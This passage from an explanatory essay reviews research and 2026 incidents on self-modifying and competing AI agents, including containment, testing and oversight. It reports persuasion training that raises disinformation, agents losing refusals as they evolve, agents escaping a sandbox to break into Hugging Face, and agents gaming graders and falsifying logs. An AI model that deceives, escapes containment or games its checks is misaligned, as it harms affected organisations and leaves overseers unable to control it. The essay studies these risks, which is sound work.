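3. Training makes the model more likely to write messages like the one most readers chose. In a second version, called text feedback, the model also learns to predict the readers' comments.

El and Zou then tested the models on new material. After training with text feedback, Llama's sales pitches beat the untrained model's in 55.9 per cent of comparisons, but Qwen's in only 50.5 per cent. The trained models won 53.0 to 54.9 per cent of election comparisons and 52.4 to 57.5 per cent on social media. GPT-4o checked the messages for harmful content, and the table gives the percentage it flagged before and after training with text feedback.

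| Harmful content | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresenting a product | 0.91 | 1.27 | 2.28 | 2.60 |
| Election disinformation | 5.70 | 7.23 | 5.08 | 6.41 |
| Populist rhetoric | 26.69 | 29.87 | 23.02 | 24.97 |
| Social media disinformation | 1.66 | 4.79 | 7.78 | 5.53 |
| Encouraging unsafe behaviour | 1.60 | 1.86 | 0.98 | 1.37 |

Nine of the ten rates rose, even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. Disinformation in Qwen's social media posts nearly tripled, which was the clearest rise. One post about a bombing gave 80 deaths when the article reported at least 78. Only Llama's rate of social media disinformation fell.

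The abstract makes the results sound stronger than they are. It pairs a 6.3 per cent increase in sales with a 14.0 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, but the sales figure comes from Llama trained without text feedback and the deception figure from Llama trained with it. Without text feedback, deceptive marketing rose by 5.7 per cent. The 14 per cent is also a relative increase, from 2.28 to 2.60 per cent of pitches, or about three more in every thousand. El and Zou ran the GPT-4o check three times, and in two runs the trained and untrained models had the same rate.

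A second version of the experiment described readers by age, sex, education and income instead of by life stories. The trained models won by similar or larger margins on average. Misrepresentation in sales pitches rose by an average of 18 per cent and populist rhetoric by 19 per cent, but election disinformation did not change on average and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. The increases in misrepresentation and populism are therefore fairly robust, while the other effects depend on the audience.

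The experiment supports the step about harmful traits in Hendrycks's argument, at least when selection depends on approval, but it involves very little competition. During training, the model competes only with its own second draft, and in the final comparison it competes with the untrained model, which never adapts.

A simulated audience may also reward the wrong things. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) compared simulated and real customers in sales conversations. After a pitch, the simulated customers considered the offer 75.2 per cent of the time and the real ones 45.3 per cent. A model that learned from the simulated customers would overestimate how well pressure works. El and Zou partly answered this objection by showing pairs of product descriptions to people, who preferred the trained Llama's version in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2 per cent. This shows that the descriptions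 were more attractive, but not that people would keep buying from a seller they had caught lying.

When El and Zou tried to train one of OpenAI's models on election material, OpenAI's systems blocked them, but El and Zou found no similar restriction on sales or social media. This is a small example of a developer acting as a breeder, and of how narrow such control can be.

### Dishonesty with and without rivals

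It isn't clear that a rival is necessary for this effect. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained models to persuade without a competitor. The models played prosecutors in historical trials from London's Old Bailey and had three turns to convince a simulated juror. Each case came with a fixed list of evidence, and a claim with no basis in the list counted as a fabrication. The reward was almost entirely the increase in the juror's belief that the defendant should be convicted.

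The smaller model raised a sceptical juror's belief, which started at 0.1, by 0.49 before training and by 0.86 afterwards. Its fabrications rose from about one per trial to more than six. The fabrication carried over to selling houses and giving nutrition advice, which the model had not been trained to do.

Some of this was probably error rather than deceit. As training went on, the models became worse at recognising their own fabrications, even when a researcher asked directly whether a statement was true. Honest methods such as logical argument were also associated with larger changes in belief. The reward did not distinguish between honest and dishonest persuasion, so training could favour whichever was easier to learn. The best remedy combined advice on acceptable methods, a few honest examples and a penalty for dishonesty, which supports the view that developers can select for honesty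 if they measure it.

*Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) has the opposite design, with real rivals but no training. Language models ran competing businesses and emailed one another. A classifier labelled 12.6 per cent of their 2,583 emails as misaligned, mostly because of false factual claims, although nothing in the set-up was designed to provoke such emails. Agents were more likely to send such emails when stock was low or after receiving one.

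The share of misaligned emails fell over time, and more capable models were neither more nor less likely to send them. These results do not fit the idea that competition makes agents steadily worse. The study shows that competing agents behave dishonestly in some circumstances, but nobody copied the successful agents, so it does not show that dishonest agents spread.

### Agents that become less safe as they change

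The other main experiment, *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025), tested whether agents become less safe as they change their own models, memory, tools or workflow (the steps they follow to do a task). The agents had no competitors.

To study changes to the model, Shao and colleagues tested systems that train on problems they generate themselves, including Absolute Zero. All became less safe, even when their training data contained nothing openly harmful. Extra safety training afterwards raised one model's rate of safe answers from 59.5 to 62.75 per cent, still below its rate before the self-training.

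In the memory experiment, a coding agent summarised its experience of repairing ordinary software over three rounds. In the workflow experiment, a search program spent 20 rounds rewriting the code that organised an agent's work, and kept the version that did best on programming problems. The researchers then gave both agents harmful coding requests. The table shows the results, including those after they added a caution to the agent's instructions as a simple remedy.

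| What changed | Response to harmful requests | Before | After | With remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory | Carried out | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Carried out | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

The workflow test comes closest to the self-rewriting agents described earlier, and its result has a fairly ordinary explanation. The winning workflow made three attempts at each task and combined them, often preferring the most detailed answer, which is rarely a refusal. If each attempt independently had a 36.3 per cent chance of being a refusal, all three would be refusals only 4.8 per cent of the time, close to the 5.6 per cent observed. Attempts at the same request are unlikely to be independent, so the match may be partly luck. But the test shows how a change that helps with programming can remove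 a safeguard without making the underlying model any more willing to do harm.

Memory could also change behaviour suddenly. In one simulation, a customer service agent behaved safely for about 50 rounds, then granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It learned to associate refunds with good ratings, and its safety had dropped sharply by round 60. The agent had selected its own habits by their ratings instead of by what its owner wanted.

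The results on tools are weaker evidence of change over time. On average, agents behaved unsafely in 65.5 per cent of tests in which they made a tool and then reused it in a riskier situation. Even the best model rejected only 7.3 per cent of outside software containing hidden malicious code, although a warning raised this to 69.0 per cent. These figures show that agents are careless with tools, which would be a weakness even if the agents stopped changing.

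Later studies support the same conclusion. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) found that safety fell early as agents learned from harmless tasks, and that no model recovered. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (2026) found that agents can save an unsafe success as a reusable skill. This is direct evidence for the step in Hendrycks's argument that new versions resemble old ones. The paper also describes a safeguard that stopped such skills from spreading, with little loss of performance.

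Shao and colleagues' findings support the claim that self-modification can introduce harmful traits that nobody chose, and that some of these traits persist. The findings do not show that such traits help an agent beat a competitor. Neither this study nor El and Zou's combined direct rivalry with open-ended rewriting of code. In El and Zou's study, only the models' weights changed, while Shao and colleagues' workflow search used a fixed test and had no opponent. Both studies measured honesty or caution, but neither tested whether agents became harder to switch off, which matters most to the catastrophic version of the argument.

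CodeClash and CATArena include direct competition and repeated rewriting, but a program that plays BattleSnake or chess has no customer to deceive or harmful request to refuse. A more direct test would let agents rewrite their own code while competing for customers, have people check the agents' claims, and compare these agents with others that made as many changes without a rival.

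## Containment, testing and oversight up to 2026

The programs in CodeClash and CATArena could do little damage because they only played games. When agents work on real computers, developers restrict what the agents can reach, test their changes, keep parts of the system out of their control, and have people review what they do.

### What a sandbox can establish

Tierra's programs ran in a sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to stop a program from affecting anything outside it. None of the 32 instructions in Ray's language could open a file or connect to a network, and the real computer handled a Tierra program only as data. A program could have escaped only if some sequence of legal instructions had triggered a flaw in the simulator, which is unlikely but possible. The Core War programs in Digital Red Queen did exploit gaps in their simulator, though only to win battles.

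An agent that repairs software or looks for security flaws can't work in such a bare environment. It has to run commands and install software, and every service that helps it do so is a possible way out. Designers can close all the routes they know about, but they can't prove there are no others. A failed escape attempt shows only that this agent did not find a way out in the time it had.

Several layers of defence help if they fail independently. If three independent layers each fail once in 100 attempts, all three fail together once in a million. But if all three depend on a shared service that fails once in 1,000 attempts, they fail together at least once in 1,000.

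### Agents that reached real systems

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill got out of their sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents should have had no internet access, but a shared internal service that supplied them with software gave them a way out and a place to leave one another messages. According to OpenAI's technical report, they reached the internet on 8 July, broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July, and copied four private code repositories. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and the next day connected it to the break-in.

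Three investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, later spent six days at OpenAI. In METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they report that about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. Many agents had impossible tasks, so they looked for ways to fool the automated scorer. The attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to find out how the scorer worked. OpenAI's figures fit this account. The 198 tasks that no model had ever solved made up 22 per cent of the test's 898 tasks, but 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed.

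Earlier, on 27 June, a monitoring tool had flagged unusual activity, but the staff on call advised that the test did not have to stop. On 5 July, after an outage, responders discovered that someone had taken control of the shared service. They took it offline and rebuilt it. The hacking tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were on the internet the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed some signs and failed to act on others, so better detection alone might not have prevented the attack.

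On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. An outside tester had mistakenly left the models connected to the internet. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic admits that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence. It later acknowledged that its pre-release audits had given no warning of misbehaviour this serious.

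Neither company names self-rewriting among the causes. OpenAI blames a combination of impossible tasks, persistence over long runs and messages from other agents. Anthropic points to recklessness in pursuit of a narrow goal, biased reasoning about whether the systems were real, and the faulty set-up. Training also contributed at OpenAI, where some tasks had rewarded models for cheating and for probing their surroundings. Both behaviours became more common as training went on. This was self-modification only in a very weak sense, because OpenAI's training process, rather than the models, changed the weights.

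OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by reward) on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold. The company also began to require stronger isolation for code that models write, and redesigned its network so that a single break-in should not give access to the internet. Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models and, for several weeks, its riskier training environments. It now asks testers to confirm that every task can be solved, which removes one reason for models to cheat.

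### When the best of many is only lucky

A sandbox limits the damage a changed program can do, but only testing can show whether the change improved it.

Suppose a system produces 80 variants of a program, all with a true success rate of 50 per cent, and tries each one on 100 tasks. Most will score between 45 and 55. The chance that any one variant scores 62 or more is only about one in 100, but the chance that at least one of the 80 does so is about 57 per cent. The best score averages about 62, so a system that keeps the top scorer will record a gain of about 12 points on average, even though nothing has improved.

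More tasks reduce the error. With 1,000 per variant, the best score averages about 54, and with 10,000 about 51.

A held-out test removes this bias because it isn't used to choose the winner. Luck doesn't carry over, so the winner would score 50 on average on 100 new tasks. This bias probably helps explain why the Darwin Gödel Machine's best Polyglot agent did worse on the full benchmark than on the tasks used in the search.

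Repeated use weakens a held-out test. Suppose developers run the whole search ten times, try each winner on the same 100 held-out tasks, and publish the best result. If all ten winners have a true success rate of 50 per cent, the published score will average nearly 58. The developers then need new tasks to get an unbiased score, because they used the old ones to choose which result to publish.

Opponents that adapt can make a test out of date even if nobody has overused the test. A program might beat most of the unfamiliar rivals in a test, then lose to a new one that has studied its code. KataGo was strong against ordinary opponents, but specially trained adversaries found a weakness that those games had not revealed. A fair test of a competing program therefore has to include new opponents trained against its latest version.

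### Statistical guarantees instead of proofs

The Gödel machine avoids adopting changes that scored well only by chance by requiring a proof that each change is an improvement, which is impractical. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof with a statistical test. The system freezes a promising candidate, compares it with the current version on fresh examples, and adopts it only if the result would be very unlikely for a change that made no improvement.

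One form of the test works like a series of bets. The system starts with 1 point and, in each comparison, bets a quarter of its points on the candidate. If only the candidate gets the example right, the total grows by a quarter, and if only the current version does, it shrinks by a quarter. Otherwise it stays the same. When the candidate is no better than the current version, the bets don't gain points on average, so the chance that the total ever reaches 40 is at most one in 40, or 2.5 per cent. The system can therefore check the total at any time and adopt the candidate if the total reaches 40, which takes at least 17 wins.

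A risk of 2.5 per cent for every candidate would add up over many attempts, so the system has an error budget for its whole life. If the budget is 5 per cent, attempt number k can use:

allowed risk = 0.05 / (k × (k + 1))

This gives 2.5 per cent for the first attempt, 0.83 for the second and 0.42 for the third, and the total never exceeds 5 per cent. If each test is valid, there is at most a 5 per cent chance that the system will ever adopt a change that doesn't help.

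Later candidates need much stronger evidence. By the tenth attempt, the imaginary total has to reach 2,200. For one modest improvement, tested on at most 512 examples, Wu and colleagues calculate that the chance of acceptance falls from 28.7 per cent at a 5 per cent risk of accepting a false improvement to 4.6 per cent at the risk allowed on the tenth attempt. A system that rarely accepts false improvements can therefore miss most of the real ones.

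Wu and colleagues tried the method on a small numerical problem in which they knew the true value of every change. A system that adopted anything that looked better on eight examples made at least one harmful change in 76.5 per cent of 2,000 runs. With the statistical test, no run adopted a useless or harmful change, but the final success rate rose only from 75.8 to 77.7 per cent, and the test needed about nine times as many comparisons. A simpler rule that allowed a 5 per cent risk on every attempt also made no mistakes, and it did slightly better with fewer comparisons. At least in this experiment, the benefit came from checking changes on fresh examples, not from limiting the total risk over the system's lifetime.

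They also ran two rounds of changes to a network that classifies images. The first change raised accuracy by 11.7 points on the images used for selection and 11.9 points on separate images, so the system adopted it. The second change seemed to raise accuracy by 0.43 points. But in 25,000 comparisons on the separate images, only the changed version was right in 401 cases and only the current version in 405, so the system kept the current version.

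The guarantee covers only the average score on one fixed kind of example. It does not limit how bad a rare failure can be, and it no longer applies if the kind of example or the evaluator changes. In a contest, a result against the current opponent may not hold after that opponent rewrites itself.

### Changes that raise the score but spoil learning

A change can also improve a program's score while making the program worse at learning. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) calls this the utility-learning tension.

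One of their examples is a program that sorts points on a line into two classes by the sign of a polynomial, and can use a more complex polynomial whenever that raises its score. Suppose it is given ten points whose classes somebody chose by tossing a coin. A polynomial of degree nine can classify all ten correctly, and each step towards it may have looked like an improvement, but the program will still be right only half the time on new points.

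Wang and colleagues prove that a self-modifying learner keeps a general guarantee that it can learn from enough examples only if there is a limit to how complex its own rules allow it to become. They propose accepting a change only if it raises the program's score on separate examples by a set margin and keeps the program's complexity below a cap that depends on the amount of training data.

The guarantee has to hold for every possible data source, so a system that exceeds the cap may still learn well in a particular case. The proof also assumes that the data source never changes, so it doesn't cover an opponent that adapts.

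*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) applies the idea to human correction. It argues that if an agent's edits make it complex enough, a limited number of corrections may no longer carry over to new situations. The argument is theoretical, but it gives developers a reason to test whether an agent still learns from correction, as well as whether it behaves properly now.

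### What the program must not be able to edit

These tests are useless if the program can change its own score. Wu and colleagues therefore keep the evaluator, the fresh examples, the acceptance test and the record of the error budget outside the code the system can edit. The Red Queen Gödel Machine replaces its judges, but they are selected using examples with known answers, which it cannot change. The program's permissions and the means of stopping it should also be kept outside the editable code, because an agent that can edit its own permissions effectively has no limits.

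Storing these parts separately is not enough if the program can reach them another way. In one training task at OpenAI, an agent had to recreate hidden software by studying its outputs. The agent instead got into the place where the original was stored, copied it, and received a reward.

During the July test, agents tried to alter the records of their actions because they wrongly believed that the scorer would check those records. METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated, always on a small scale. OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. These two accounts are hard to reconcile, though they may concern different runs or different records.

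Even if the programs can't change their evaluator, it can still reward the wrong thing, just as the agents that Everitt and colleagues studied can preserve a badly chosen goal.

If a harmful change gets through, developers can use a version history to restore an earlier state. In February 2026, Anthropic undid three days of training on its Mythos Preview model after seeing signs that the model was gaming its rewards. It also changed the training environments, because otherwise the model would probably have learned the same habits again.

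Rollback requires developers to work out when the problem began, and it cannot undo effects outside the system, such as the copying of Hugging Face's code. Restoring only part of a system can also leave the cause in place. When OpenAI rebuilt its shared service, the agents lost their first message board. But the model had trained while that board was in use, and agents set up a new one two days later.

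### What no checker can decide

Ideally, a reviewer would read a changed program and determine whether it was safe before anyone ran it. A theorem that the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953 limits any general method for doing this. It shows that no procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether what the program computes has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do.

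The reason is that such a procedure could also solve a problem that Alan Turing proved unsolvable in 1936. Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program will ever print the word "delete". Take any program P, and write a new program that runs P with its output hidden and then prints "delete". The new program prints the word exactly when P finishes. The checker could therefore tell whether any given program finishes, which Turing showed no procedure can do in every case.

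People can still verify some programs despite Rice's theorem. A program whose only instruction is to print "hello" will never print "delete", and researchers have proved that seL4, a small operating-system kernel, meets its formal specification. A checker can also avoid the theorem's limit by rejecting every program it can't verify, including some that are safe, or by accepting only programs in a restricted language.

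A self-modifying program could therefore keep a proven property for ever if it made only changes whose proofs a fixed checker had accepted. If its successors also had to choose their own changes by proof, the Löbian obstacle would arise. The property also has to be stated exactly, which is feasible for "never writes outside this folder", but nobody has a formal definition of "never deceives a customer" that a checker could apply to a large language model.

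### Reviewing changes at machine speed

People can judge things that nobody knows how to define formally, but they read slowly. An agent that made a 400-line change every ten minutes, day and night, would produce 57,600 changed lines a day. A reviewer who reads 300 lines an hour for six hours a day covers 1,800, so keeping up would take 32 reviewers.

Investigators at OpenAI had 70,000 messages to read, which would take more than 190 hours at ten seconds each, and about 1,300 very long transcripts. They had to hand over much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

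By spring 2026, Anthropic was creating training environments faster than it could check them, so in April it froze all changes to active environments for about a month. It found problems in over 10 per cent of them. Later, human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings from automated monitors as false alarms, and flawed environments stayed in use longer.

Companies increasingly use AI monitors to select activity for human review. OpenAI's monitors examine a model's internal activity, actions and written reasoning, and are meant to issue an alert within 30 minutes of finding something suspicious. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the work unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the activity it monitors.

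OpenAI says this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is plausible, but by then OpenAI knew what to look for. An hour is short compared with the three days between the agents reaching the internet and the break-in, but it would be too long if a future attack took minutes.

Monitoring a model's reasoning works only if the model writes down what it is really doing. OpenAI's agents wrote openly in their reasoning about trying to deceive the automated graders. But Anthropic discovered that it had accidentally trained on models' reasoning in a fraction of its training runs. It tries to avoid this because it can teach a model to hide its intentions.

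Outside investigators can check a company's account of an incident. According to The Decoder, METR wants them to establish which safeguards were active, whether agents deceived people, which training caused the behaviour, and whether the planned remedies would work. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

### What laboratories and governments require

The policy debate is mostly about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems. The Los Angeles Times article *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) reports that some companies count any contribution by AI to improving a model as self-improvement, while others count only a process that runs without people. Anthropic said in September that Claude led 26 per cent of its model research and development, under human supervision.

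In *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (October 2026), Sarma, Steratore and colleagues found that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. They also found no systematic reporting by laboratories on how much of their research is automated. Without such figures, outsiders would struggle to check whether a company was obeying a limit on automation.

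The companies set some of the rules themselves. OpenAI requires its new monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in reinforcement learning or tests. For Astra, a more capable model, it requires monitoring of all tool use.

Specific legal limits have been slower to appear in the United States. In February 2026, Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* found no such limits on what laboratories could do with systems produced by recursive self-improvement. The risk framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, is voluntary. The National Law Review's *When AI Runs Itself* says that most such frameworks assume a human can observe a system and intervene, which may not remain true.

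California recently passed two laws, one creating a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems and the other a register of AI auditors. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) summarises further recommendations, released by Governor Gavin Newsom on 18 November, that had not become law. They would require independent testing throughout training and use, and verified plans for shutting models down. They would also let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap recursive self-improvement.

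On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier of AI capabilities before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could grow over time. Lotz's *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026) reported the same day that Anthropic had also delayed training its next model.

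Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He supposes, optimistically in his view, that the process takes six more generations of models once it gets going. Six waits would add at most 84 days. The actual delay may be shorter, because the announced rule lets Anthropic's older models continue the same research during each wait. The rule also does not bind any other company.
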